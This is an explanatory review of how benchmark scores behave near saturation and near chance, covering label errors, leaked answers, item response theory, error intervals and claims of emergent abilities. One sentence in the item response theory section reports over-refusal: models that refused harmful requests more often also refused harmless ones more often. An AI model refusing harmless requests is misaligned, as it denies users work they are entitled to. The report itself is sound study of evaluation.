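Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 widely used text benchmarks. The index was high or very high for 29 of them, and very high for 14 of those. They then looked for properties of the benchmarks, such as age, size and format, that were associated with saturation.

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and test size had the most consistent links to saturation. The effect of age looks weak by itself, since 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of work against the same fixed questions gradually bring the best models' scores closer together, but say their data can't establish the cause.

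Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula always gives a lower index for a larger $n$ if the two scores are held fixed. The result is still useful to someone designing a benchmark, since more questions make small differences easier to see.

Many evaluators keep their test questions secret to stop models from training on them. Akhtar and colleagues found similar saturation indices for public and private benchmarks, and conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to detect even a fairly large protective effect, so the study gives no good evidence either way about whether secrecy helps.

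The comparison of answer formats was better balanced, with 28 closed-ended benchmarks and 31 open-ended ones, and showed no meaningful difference in saturation. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average. Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than others of similar age, although ARC-AGI was one of the examples.

Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, such as leaked questions or wrong official answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. These 40 were more saturated than the rest, and also older. Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a benchmark with known problems the worst case, because people may believe a question about the models' abilities is settled.

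### Are the last errors only label errors?

People most often treat a saturated benchmark as solved because they attribute the last few errors to label errors, meaning questions whose official answer is wrong or that have no single right answer. Label errors do make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve, because the models' real errors disappear. Suppose two of the 200 questions have a wrong official answer, and a model that gives the true answer loses the point. These two questions could account for at most two of model A's 146 errors and two of B's 70, but they could account for both of C's.

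ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, provides good evidence of this effect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares the labels on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with two later rounds of human labelling and finds that 11.1% are wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in the study got wrong, 61% had wrong labels. Keeping only the questions that current models fail, a popular way to make a saturated benchmark hard again, therefore also selects for label errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that benchmarks built from parts of ImageNet have label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's.

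The same result also counts against the argument. Even among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 39% had a correct label, so attributing every error to a bad label would have meant overlooking hundreds of real failures.

Benchmark errors can cause a larger share of apparent failures in difficult subjects, where writing a correct answer key is hard. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert review of six physics benchmarks, in which benchmark errors caused 63% of the apparent failures that the experts checked. On two of the six, the marking program was the main problem. On the corrected sets, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems at least once in four attempts. Several of those sets leave out the faulty problems, so their scores before and after correction cover different questions.

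### Fifteen benchmarks after cleaning

The most direct test of the argument is to remove the label errors and see whether any failures are left. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues did this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), using between 109 and 600 questions from each of fifteen older benchmarks. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, logic, reading comprehension, tables, pronouns and images.

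They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the official answer. They corrected the official answer if it was wrong and the question was sound, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, starts with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty. Another asks how many fish two children caught, when their catch includes starfish. For the image benchmark, they relabelled every question, not just those that caused disagreement.

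Vendrow and colleagues removed 352 of the 600 questions in the image benchmark, many of which nobody could have answered from the picture. They removed 310 of the 3,062 questions in the other benchmarks (10%) and corrected the answers to another 26. Two sets of computer-generated logic puzzles needed no changes, but SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes deliberately unanswerable questions, lost more than a third of its sample.

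| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Corrected | Average errors before | Average errors after | Share of errors due to labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Label errors caused most of the apparent failures in eight of the fourteen text benchmarks, so people who blamed the labels were often largely right. They were wrong about GSM8K, which developers had begun to drop from their reports as saturated. About half of the apparent failures there were real model errors, and all 24 model versions in the study got at least one of the 274 valid problems wrong. Nearly all the errors on the pronoun questions were also real. For example, most models answered incorrectly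 when asked what got full of ink when someone stirred coffee with a pen.

A model can also be marked correct on a flawed question. Vendrow and colleagues found 27 flawed questions in the GSM8K sample, but cleaning the sample lowered the average number of errors by only five. The models had given the official answer to most of the flawed questions, perhaps because they read an ambiguous sentence the same way its author did. So an evaluator can't estimate a model's real errors by subtracting the number of flawed questions from the number of wrong answers.

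Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses some bad questions. If every model gives the official answer, nobody inspects the question, even if it is ambiguous or the answer is wrong. Their counts of bad questions are therefore minimums. A stronger model that responds correctly to one of these missed questions could be marked wrong on the cleaned benchmark.

These results come from models available in January 2025, which are now far behind the best. More recent evidence on GSM8K suggests that real failures have become rarer. *VeRA* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the original 1,319 problems (44 errors) and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.1% (38 errors). The models shared 28 of these errors, and *VeRA* uses shared errors as a rough sign of a flawed problem. On rewritten versions of the problems, both scores rose to 98.6% and the shared errors fell to ten. The remaining errors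 could include both real mistakes and errors caused by flaws that survived the rewriting.

The whole GSM8K test now also has a cleaned version, which keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 problems, according to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026), so about 8% were beyond repair. Vendrow and colleagues removed a similar share from their smaller sample.

For the newest models, *Humanity's First Exam* has the strongest evidence of real failures on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of 251 task families after checking for ambiguity, errors in the answer key and similar defects. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the remaining model answers that had been marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly correct or defensible. A human review would be more convincing, but the 3% figure would have to be far too low for label errors to explain most of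 the failures.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified has a different kind of label error. In each of its 500 tasks, a model gets a description of a problem in an open-source program and has to write a fix. The fix is graded by whether it passes a set of hidden automatic tests, not by comparison with an official answer. A correct fix therefore fails if the tests require something that the description doesn't mention.

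Engineers had already screened these tasks for such faults. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI published the best 500 in 2024. Progress later slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

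In 49 of these tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task is to make a program read type hints in Python code. Its tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The last seven tasks had other faults.

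The 59.4% applies only to the often-failed tasks that OpenAI reviewed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and a best score of 80.9% would suggest that the benchmark was close to saturation.

Models have since scored well above that level. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June 2026. At 95%, a model fails only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those may have been difficult but possible, since OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible". A strong model might also guess some of the hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code.

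Another explanation is that the models were trained on the answers. The tasks come from public code, and OpenAI found that each of the leading models it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes from memory. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` setting, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that this setting had appeared in a later version of the software. A score higher than a careful reading of the questions should allow is a reason to suspect that the answers leaked.

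Wrong official answers can be useful in the same way. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for label errors in seven benchmarks. For each question, they fitted two curves, one in which very strong models always match the official answer and one in which they never do. If the second curve fits better, the official answer is probably wrong. Of the 200 questions this method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, according to a GPT-5.4 summary of several strong models' opinions.

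Land and Bikel then checked which models agreed with the wrong answers. One reward model (a model that scores other models' replies) agreed with them 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The benchmark may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of test. The method can't distinguish between these explanations. It also shares some of the blind spot in the cleaning by Vendrow and colleagues, because it can't fit a curve to a question that every model answers in the same way.

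### Questions with no single right answer

Correcting the answer key doesn't help when a question has no single correct answer. Suppose 20 of the 200 questions have two equally reasonable readings, and the official answer follows one of them. A model that understands every question perfectly would match the key on about half of the 20, so its expected score would be 190, or 95%. Model C's 99% would then be four percentage points above the score expected from understanding alone, and the evaluator should ask whether C was lucky, had learned the question writers' habits, or had seen the answers.

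Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a general version of this limit. Let $H(Y)$ be the uncertainty about the target answer before anyone sees the question, and $I(X;Y)$ the part of this uncertainty that the question removes. The reliability ceiling of the task is

$$R^{*}=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

For arithmetic, the question determines the answer, so $R^{*}$ is 1. For other tasks, Majumdar divides the shortfall from 1 into two parts. More information can remove the first part, for example when a medical question leaves out a test result. The second part remains however much information the model receives, because people legitimately disagree about what a good answer is, as in creative writing. A larger model can't overcome either limit, since it still receives only the question.

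$R^{*}$ is a share of uncertainty, not a maximum accuracy. In a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common overall and each question makes one of them 90% likely, the best possible accuracy is 90%, but $R^{*}$ is only 0.53.

Majumdar looked for such limits in practice by applying the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues to several kinds of benchmark. The saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks had a high index, although most of them had top scores well below the maximum. Top scores on two question-answering benchmarks with many ambiguous questions also levelled off far below the maximum.

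Ambiguity would produce this pattern, but so would stagnation, and the index can't separate them. The best models may be stuck at the same level because nobody could do better, or because they all lack the same skill. Experts' independent answers would help show which. If the experts also disagree with the official answer on a fifth of the questions, a ceiling near 80% is plausible. If they almost always agree with it, the models can still improve.

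### What the wrong answers reveal

People often read a model's wrong answers to find its faults, such as a topic it doesn't know or a kind of reasoning it gets wrong. This works best when the model fails much more often on some kinds of question than on others. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions ask about the order of events.

| Model | Wrong on the 40 order questions | Wrong on the other 160 | What an evaluator can conclude |
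|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 117 | Nothing specific: about 73% wrong on both |
| B | 30 | 40 | A clear weakness: 75% wrong against 25% |
| C | 2 | 0 | A hint at most |

Model B's weakness is easy to see because B does much better on everything else. Model A may have the same trouble with the order of events, but its results elsewhere are no better, so the weakness doesn't stand out. Both of Model C's errors fall among the 40 questions, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time if the evaluator had chosen that group in advance. But an evaluator who looks at the errors first and then searches for something they have in common will nearly always find it. Either error might also be a correct answer marked wrong because of a bad label.

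A model that scores near chance gets many questions wrong, but if it is guessing, those wrong answers carry no information about why it failed. Running the test again with the options in a new order can show whether it is guessing. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random will repeat an earlier wrong choice about a quarter of the time. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong option, wherever it appears in the list, has a misconception or is following some cue in the wording.

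When models score near the ceiling, evaluators can pool errors across models and runs to have more to study. Kelly and colleagues collected 5,552 wrong answers from 18 models and six runs of every prompt, and 73% of them involved visual perception. This share is partly due to the test itself, since 58% of the tasks included images. Pooled errors also reflect the models as a group, and an individual model may have a quite different weakness.

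Another option is to test whether a single error reflects a wider fault. On DROP, a reading test, Vendrow and colleagues noticed a question that asked which of two events happened second. Nine models gave the event that happened first, and several stated in their reasoning that it was the first. To check whether this was an accident, Vendrow and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 new passages with a clear order of events, and asked about each pair of events both ways round. Three models got more than 85% of these 100 questions wrong. Guessing would have given 50%, so these models were reliably choosing the wrong event, although the typical error rate on the cleaned DROP benchmark was under 3%.

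They followed up another pair of errors in the same way. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because nobody can hire part of a bus, even though 737 is already a whole number. In new problems of this type, it made the same mistake about 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had more divisors.

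The nine models that missed the original DROP question each lost one point. On the new questions, some of them were wrong nearly every time and others much less often. One such question could show that a fault existed, but the evaluators needed another hundred to find out which models had it severely.

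## How much a score says about ability near the floor and the ceiling

Model C's 99% is the most precise of the three scores. By the usual formula, its standard error is 0.7 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for model A and 3.4 for model B. But an evaluator learns much less from the 200 questions about C's ability than about B's, and least about A's. A precise estimate of accuracy can still leave ability uncertain, because near the floor and the ceiling, a large change in ability barely changes accuracy.

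### Accuracy and log-odds

If a model has a probability $p$ of answering each of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A model that is nearly always right would get nearly the same score on any similar test, because luck can change its score only slightly.

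The log-odds of a right answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, magnify differences between scores near 0% and 100%. They are 0 at 50%, 0.62 at 65%, 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%, so the step from 99% to 99.9% is as large as the one from 50% to 91%. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of models' cultural knowledge in different languages, gives a reason to use this scale. In a simple statistical model without guessing, the difference between two log-odds on the same question equals the difference in ability, however hard the question is.

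Accuracy changes by only $p(1-p)$ for each unit of log-odds, so converting a standard error from one scale to the other means dividing by that product:

$$\text{SE}(\text{log-odds})=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

On this scale, the same product that made C's standard error small makes it large. The standard error is 0.15 for B and 0.71 for C.

Most of Model A's right answers on a four-option test are probably lucky guesses, but the log-odds formula treats them as signs of ability. The formula gives A a value of 0.16, which suggests that the test measures A almost as well as it measures B. That would be right for an open-ended test, where lucky guesses are rare, but not for this one.

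### The information in one question

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, allows for guessing. It estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question from the same table of right and wrong answers. In the version for multiple choice, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out, a test-taker of ability $\theta$ is right with probability

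$$P=c+(1-c)\,F,\qquad F=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is its discrimination (how steeply the chance of success rises with ability) and $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing, with $F$ in place of the share of known answers.

The information in a question, also known as Fisher information, compares how fast the chance of success changes with ability to how noisy a single answer is:

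$$I=\frac{(dP/d\theta)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

$F$ rises with ability at the rate $aF(1-F)$, so $P$ rises at $a(1-c)F(1-F)$. Because $F=\frac{P-c}{1-c}$ and $1-F=\frac{1-P}{1-c}$, that slope equals $a\frac{(P-c)(1-P)}{1-c}$. Squaring it and dividing by $P(1-P)$ gives

$$I=a^2\,\frac{(P-c)^2\,(1-P)}{(1-c)^2\,P}$$

With no guessing, this reduces to $a^2P(1-P)$, the product used in the log-odds formula. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. For 200 questions of equal difficulty, with $a=1$ and $c=0.25$, the results are as follows.

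| Model | Accuracy | Standard error of accuracy (points) | Standard error of log-odds | Information per question | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 3.1 | 0.16 | 0.0019 | 1.61 |
| B | 65% | 3.4 | 0.15 | 0.153 | 0.18 |
| C | 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.0098 | 0.71 |

A question gives about 80 times as much information about B as about A, and about 16 times as much as about C. Measuring A as precisely as B would take about 16,000 such questions, and measuring C as precisely would take about 3,100. A four-option question is most informative about a model with a 68% chance of answering it correctly, and B's chance is close to that. If models couldn't guess, the most informative chance would be 50%.

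Scores near either end carry little information about ability, but for different reasons. The questions are so easy for C that a change in its ability would change few of its answers. A's answers vary a lot, but nearly all of that variation is luck.

For A, even the standard error of 1.61 is only a rough guide, because the curve bends sharply near chance. Under the formula, a score of 34%, the top of A's plausible range, corresponds to an ability two units below the questions' difficulty. The range also includes scores at or below 25%, which correspond to no finite ability, so the test can show that A is weak but not how weak it is.

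The ratios of 80 and 16 also depend on the questions being equally difficult. If A had a 65% chance on ten questions and guessed on the other 190, its expected score would still be 54, but the total information would be 1.5 instead of 0.4, all of it from those ten questions. Unequal difficulty can also reduce information. If C were certain to get 194 questions right and had a 65% chance on the other six, its expected score would hardly change, but its information would fall by half.

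*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows the same pattern in real questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The questions that gave the most information about a model's ability were those with a difficulty close to that ability. Much easier or harder questions added little, even when they had high discrimination, meaning that they sharply separate models just above their difficulty from models just below it. This is why some tests choose each new question to match the current estimate of ability.

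### Objections to applying this to language models

Item response theory makes three assumptions that are questionable for language models: that a single number describes ability, that answers to different questions are independent once ability is fixed, and that more ability never lowers the chance of success.

There is good evidence that varied tests do not measure a single ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. One factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so high ability on one benchmark tended to go with low ability on another.

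*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) defends the assumption of a single ability by arguing that all these models learn mainly by predicting internet text, which may outweigh their other differences. This assumption is more plausible for tests of academic knowledge than for tests of refusals, but capability tests can also give conflicting results. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) note that OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, but it consistently ranked in the bottom half of 24 models on their proof-writing and proof-checking tasks.

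The independence assumption fails when several questions share a passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. The formula then counts the same evidence several times and overstates the information. The third assumption fails when a question's official answer is wrong. Land and Bikel's method flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions as possible cases.

A more practical objection is that benchmarks have too few test-takers. Human tests often have thousands, while a benchmark may have more questions than models to answer them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how much this matters by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each separately. On one benchmark, the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half. On another benchmark, they kept 38%. Adding mild prior assumptions about plausible values raised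 these figures to 68% and 76%.

Difficulty is hardest to estimate for questions at the extremes. The best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity for a question that every model passes and plus infinity for one that every model fails. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions with no variation in results. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions (8%) on which every text-generating model gave the same answer, usually the right one. They also restricted difficulty to a fixed range. If almost every model passes a question, its fitted difficulty may therefore depend more on the limits the researchers set than on the models' answers.

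Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on at most one of their eight benchmarks. But nearly all of these benchmarks tested whether a free-text reply was safe, with no options to guess from, so the result doesn't show that guessing is unimportant on multiple-choice tests.

### How much information real benchmarks contain

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted a version of the model to the answers of 12 language models, eight strong and four weak, on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. Even the hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. Today's models are much stronger than those 12, so the gap on these benchmarks has probably widened.

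The effect of a two-unit gap between a model's ability and a question's difficulty depends on the question's discrimination. Without guessing, a question with a discrimination of 1 would still give about 42% of its maximum information at that distance. One with a discrimination of 3 would give about 1%, because its curve is steep near its own difficulty and nearly flat elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues saw this effect when they picked the 1,000 questions with the highest discrimination. Those questions separated strong models from weak ones, but the strong models' scores on them had almost no variance.

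*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) calculated how many of 29,309 of the same questions are practically useless at each level of ability, defined as having an information value below 0.0001. It did this twice, first treating each question's estimated difficulty as exact, then averaging over the range of difficulties consistent with the data.

| Level of ability among the 12 models | Near-zero information, difficulty treated as exact | Near-zero information, averaged over uncertain difficulty |
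|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 70.2% | 9.3% |
| 25th percentile | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| 75th percentile | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| Highest | 88.0% | 6.5% |

The collapse at the extremes is large only in the first calculation. But the second doesn't show that most questions are useful there, because the threshold of 0.0001 is very low, and even a small chance that a question suits the model is enough to raise the average above it. Model A's questions carry 0.0019 each, 19 times the threshold, yet they are nearly useless for measuring A. In both calculations, useless questions are most common at the two ends.

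Mandujano Reyes also reports that only two of the 66 pairs of models could be told apart with confidence. This is hard to believe, since the models range from small 2023 models to DeepSeek-V3. With 29,309 questions, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy would normally be statistically clear, so the method probably overstates the uncertainty in ability.

Safety benchmarks often have strong ceiling effects, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues studied six of these benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time. No model scored that high on three of the other benchmarks.

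On WMDP-Bio (dangerous biological knowledge), SafetyBench and AIR-Bench 2024, most questions had low discrimination and a few had very high discrimination. Discrimination varied much less on SimpleSafety, a set of 100 prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it varied about tenfold within each of their benchmarks. The information a question gives about a model depends on the square of the question's discrimination, so two questions that a model passes equally often can differ a hundredfold in how much information they give about it.

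Spagliardi and colleagues say that item response theory still separates the 67 models that the raw score bunches together, because their estimated abilities run from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the change of scale. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% are 3.8 units apart in log-odds, even without fitting an item response model. The lowest- and highest-scoring models in the group do differ, with 43 unsafe replies against one. But the log-odds scale makes the difference between a model with one unsafe reply and a model with three look larger without making it more certain, since they are about 1.1 units apart with a standard error of about 1.2.

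Scores can also bunch together for reasons other than compression near 100%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, where the models scored 87.6% and 91%, and on a proof-writing task, where they scored 35% and 94%. In log-odds, the gap is 0.36 on the first and 3.4 on the second. The proof-writing task separates these two models far better even after allowing for the ceiling, either because its questions distinguish better between stronger and weaker models or because it measures a different skill.

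### Two errors, or none

Two errors in 200 questions are too few to estimate model C's error rate precisely. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains the true error rates that would make this result reasonably likely. At a true rate of 0.12%, the chance of two or more errors is 2.5%, and at 3.6%, the chance of two or fewer is 2.5%. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.12% to 3.6%, and its upper end is about 30 times its lower end.

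If C had made no errors, the upper limit would follow from a short calculation. The chance of no errors in $n$ questions is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a model makes no errors on n questions, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. A perfect score on 200 questions is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without an error. The rule also works at the floor of an open-ended test, where a model that solves none of 200 problems may still have a 1.5% chance of solving each one. For a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, the 3 becomes 3.7.

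Most published error bars use a normal approximation instead, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors.

| Errors in 200 | Normal approximation | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 2 (model C) | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 70 (model B) | 28% to 42% | 29% to 42% | 28% to 42% |

The methods agree for B, but for C the normal approximation gives an interval that includes impossible negative error rates and has too low an upper limit. After a perfect score, its standard error is zero, which implies complete certainty that the model never errs. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) derive the condition under which the interval leaves the possible range. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) On any large test, this happens when the model gets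 three or fewer questions wrong, or three or fewer right, so near a perfect score, adding questions helps only if the model gets some of them wrong.

In a simulation of 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracies, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time when there were 100 questions. That figure averages over accuracies from 0 to 100%, and coverage can be lower near either end. A model with a true error rate of 1% will make no errors on 200 questions 13% of the time, and the normal interval will miss the true accuracy every time that happens. At that error rate and number of questions, the interval's actual coverage is about 86%.

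Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. They find the exact interval somewhat too wide in practice. For C, all three methods give practically the same upper limit, but they all assume that the questions are independent. In simulations with groups of related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at small sample sizes.

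### One percentage point, or half the errors

A rise from 98% to 99% halves the errors, from two in 100 to one, while a rise from 65% to 66% removes only one error in 35. Both are rises of one percentage point, but in log-odds the first is about 16 times as large as the second.

The difference in points shows how many more answers out of 100 will be right. The error ratio is more useful when each error does serious harm or when errors accumulate. If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37%.

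Some evaluators report the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of a right answer by the other's. For scores of 99% and 98%, the odds ratio is 2.02, almost the same as the ratio of the models' error rates, which is 2. For scores of 66% and 65%, both ratios are close to 1.

Near the ceiling, error ratios compare two very small counts. Suppose model C makes two errors on a 200-question test, and model D makes four on a separate test of 200 similar questions. The data are consistent with D's true error rate being anywhere from 0.3 to 22 times C's. If D and C had made 200 and 100 errors on 10,000 questions each, the range would be 1.6 to 2.5. Label errors can also distort the ratio. If they caused both of C's errors and two of D's, D would have two real errors and C none, making the ratio infinite. A claim that a new model "halves the error rate" should therefore include both error counts.

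### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Since a test registers little change in ability near its floor, a model could improve for a long time before its score rose. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews a dispute in which this possibility is central. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They catalogued 137 examples, in which scores typically stayed near chance up to some model size and then climbed steeply. If dangerous abilities also appeared this way, tests on small models would give no warning.

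Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produces the sudden jump in accuracy as models grow. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its accuracy is $p^5$.

| Chance of each token being right | Average wrong tokens out of 5 | Chance of a fully right answer | Expected right answers out of 200 |
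|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 6 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% | 34 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 118 |

The second column improves steadily, while the last stays near zero and then rises sharply. A limited number of questions makes low ability even harder to detect. On a 200-question test, the model in the first row would get every question wrong 61% of the time, and an evaluator might conclude that it had no ability.

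Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as model size increased, but the improvement was gradual when they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them. When they generated more test problems, they found that even the smallest model was above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. They also produced jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

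This was a strong argument against reading a flat line as a lack of ability. The jump in accuracy still matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a user who needs right sums would notice the change. The argument left open whether every jump would disappear under a smoother score.

Later work suggests that some abilities do not improve steadily while accuracy is at chance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training on MMLU and a Chinese equivalent. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after the training loss (the error in predicting text) had fallen below a certain level. The probability and the Brier score are continuous, so they should have shown any steady progress the models made while accuracy was still at chance.

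*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition many times, changing only the random starting point. The results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single bad token determines that score, much as it does with exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues had objected to scores that magnify small changes, and a continuous score can do that too. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several measures at the same point in training, so it does not rely on one score. These measures describe the text the model produces, such as its word lengths and vocabulary, so they bear only indirectly on benchmark abilities.

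A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems right, so a score at the floor is ambiguous. The model may be improving in a way the test can't detect, or it may not have started to improve. Berti and colleagues also describe how the average can stay flat because performance on easy and hard questions moves in opposite directions as models grow.

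*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone claims that a model has suddenly gained an ability. Evaluators should use a continuous score where possible, separate questions by difficulty, vary the prompts, and remove worked examples from them. They should also look inside the model for signs of progress before the visible jump.

### Continuous measures for models at the floor

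A continuous measure can detect a difference from chance that accuracy misses. Model A's score of 27% is less than one standard error above chance. Suppose the evaluator also records the probability A gives to the right option, which averages 0.27 and nearly always lies between 0.17 and 0.37. Over 200 questions, the standard error of that average is about 0.0035, so 0.27 is nearly six standard errors above 0.25. This is clear evidence that A is doing something better than blind guessing, although it may only be favouring a letter that is correct slightly more often than the others.

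The gain depends on the model being unsure. If A put nearly all its probability on one option each time, the recorded values would be close to 0 or 1 and about as noisy as right-or-wrong marks.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses item response theory to combine such probabilities with right-or-wrong answers from models that don't reveal them. In simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the estimates of the questions' properties more than adding models with only right-or-wrong answers did. Part of this advantage arose because Takayama and Shimizu gave the simulated probabilities less noise than the simulated answers. They did not test models at the floor separately.

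Their method also assumes that the probability a model gives to the right option equals, on average, its chance of answering correctly. When they combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards, one with probabilities and one with right-or-wrong answers, the estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two. This kind of measure is unavailable for many current models, because a model that reasons at length before answering has no single next-token probability.

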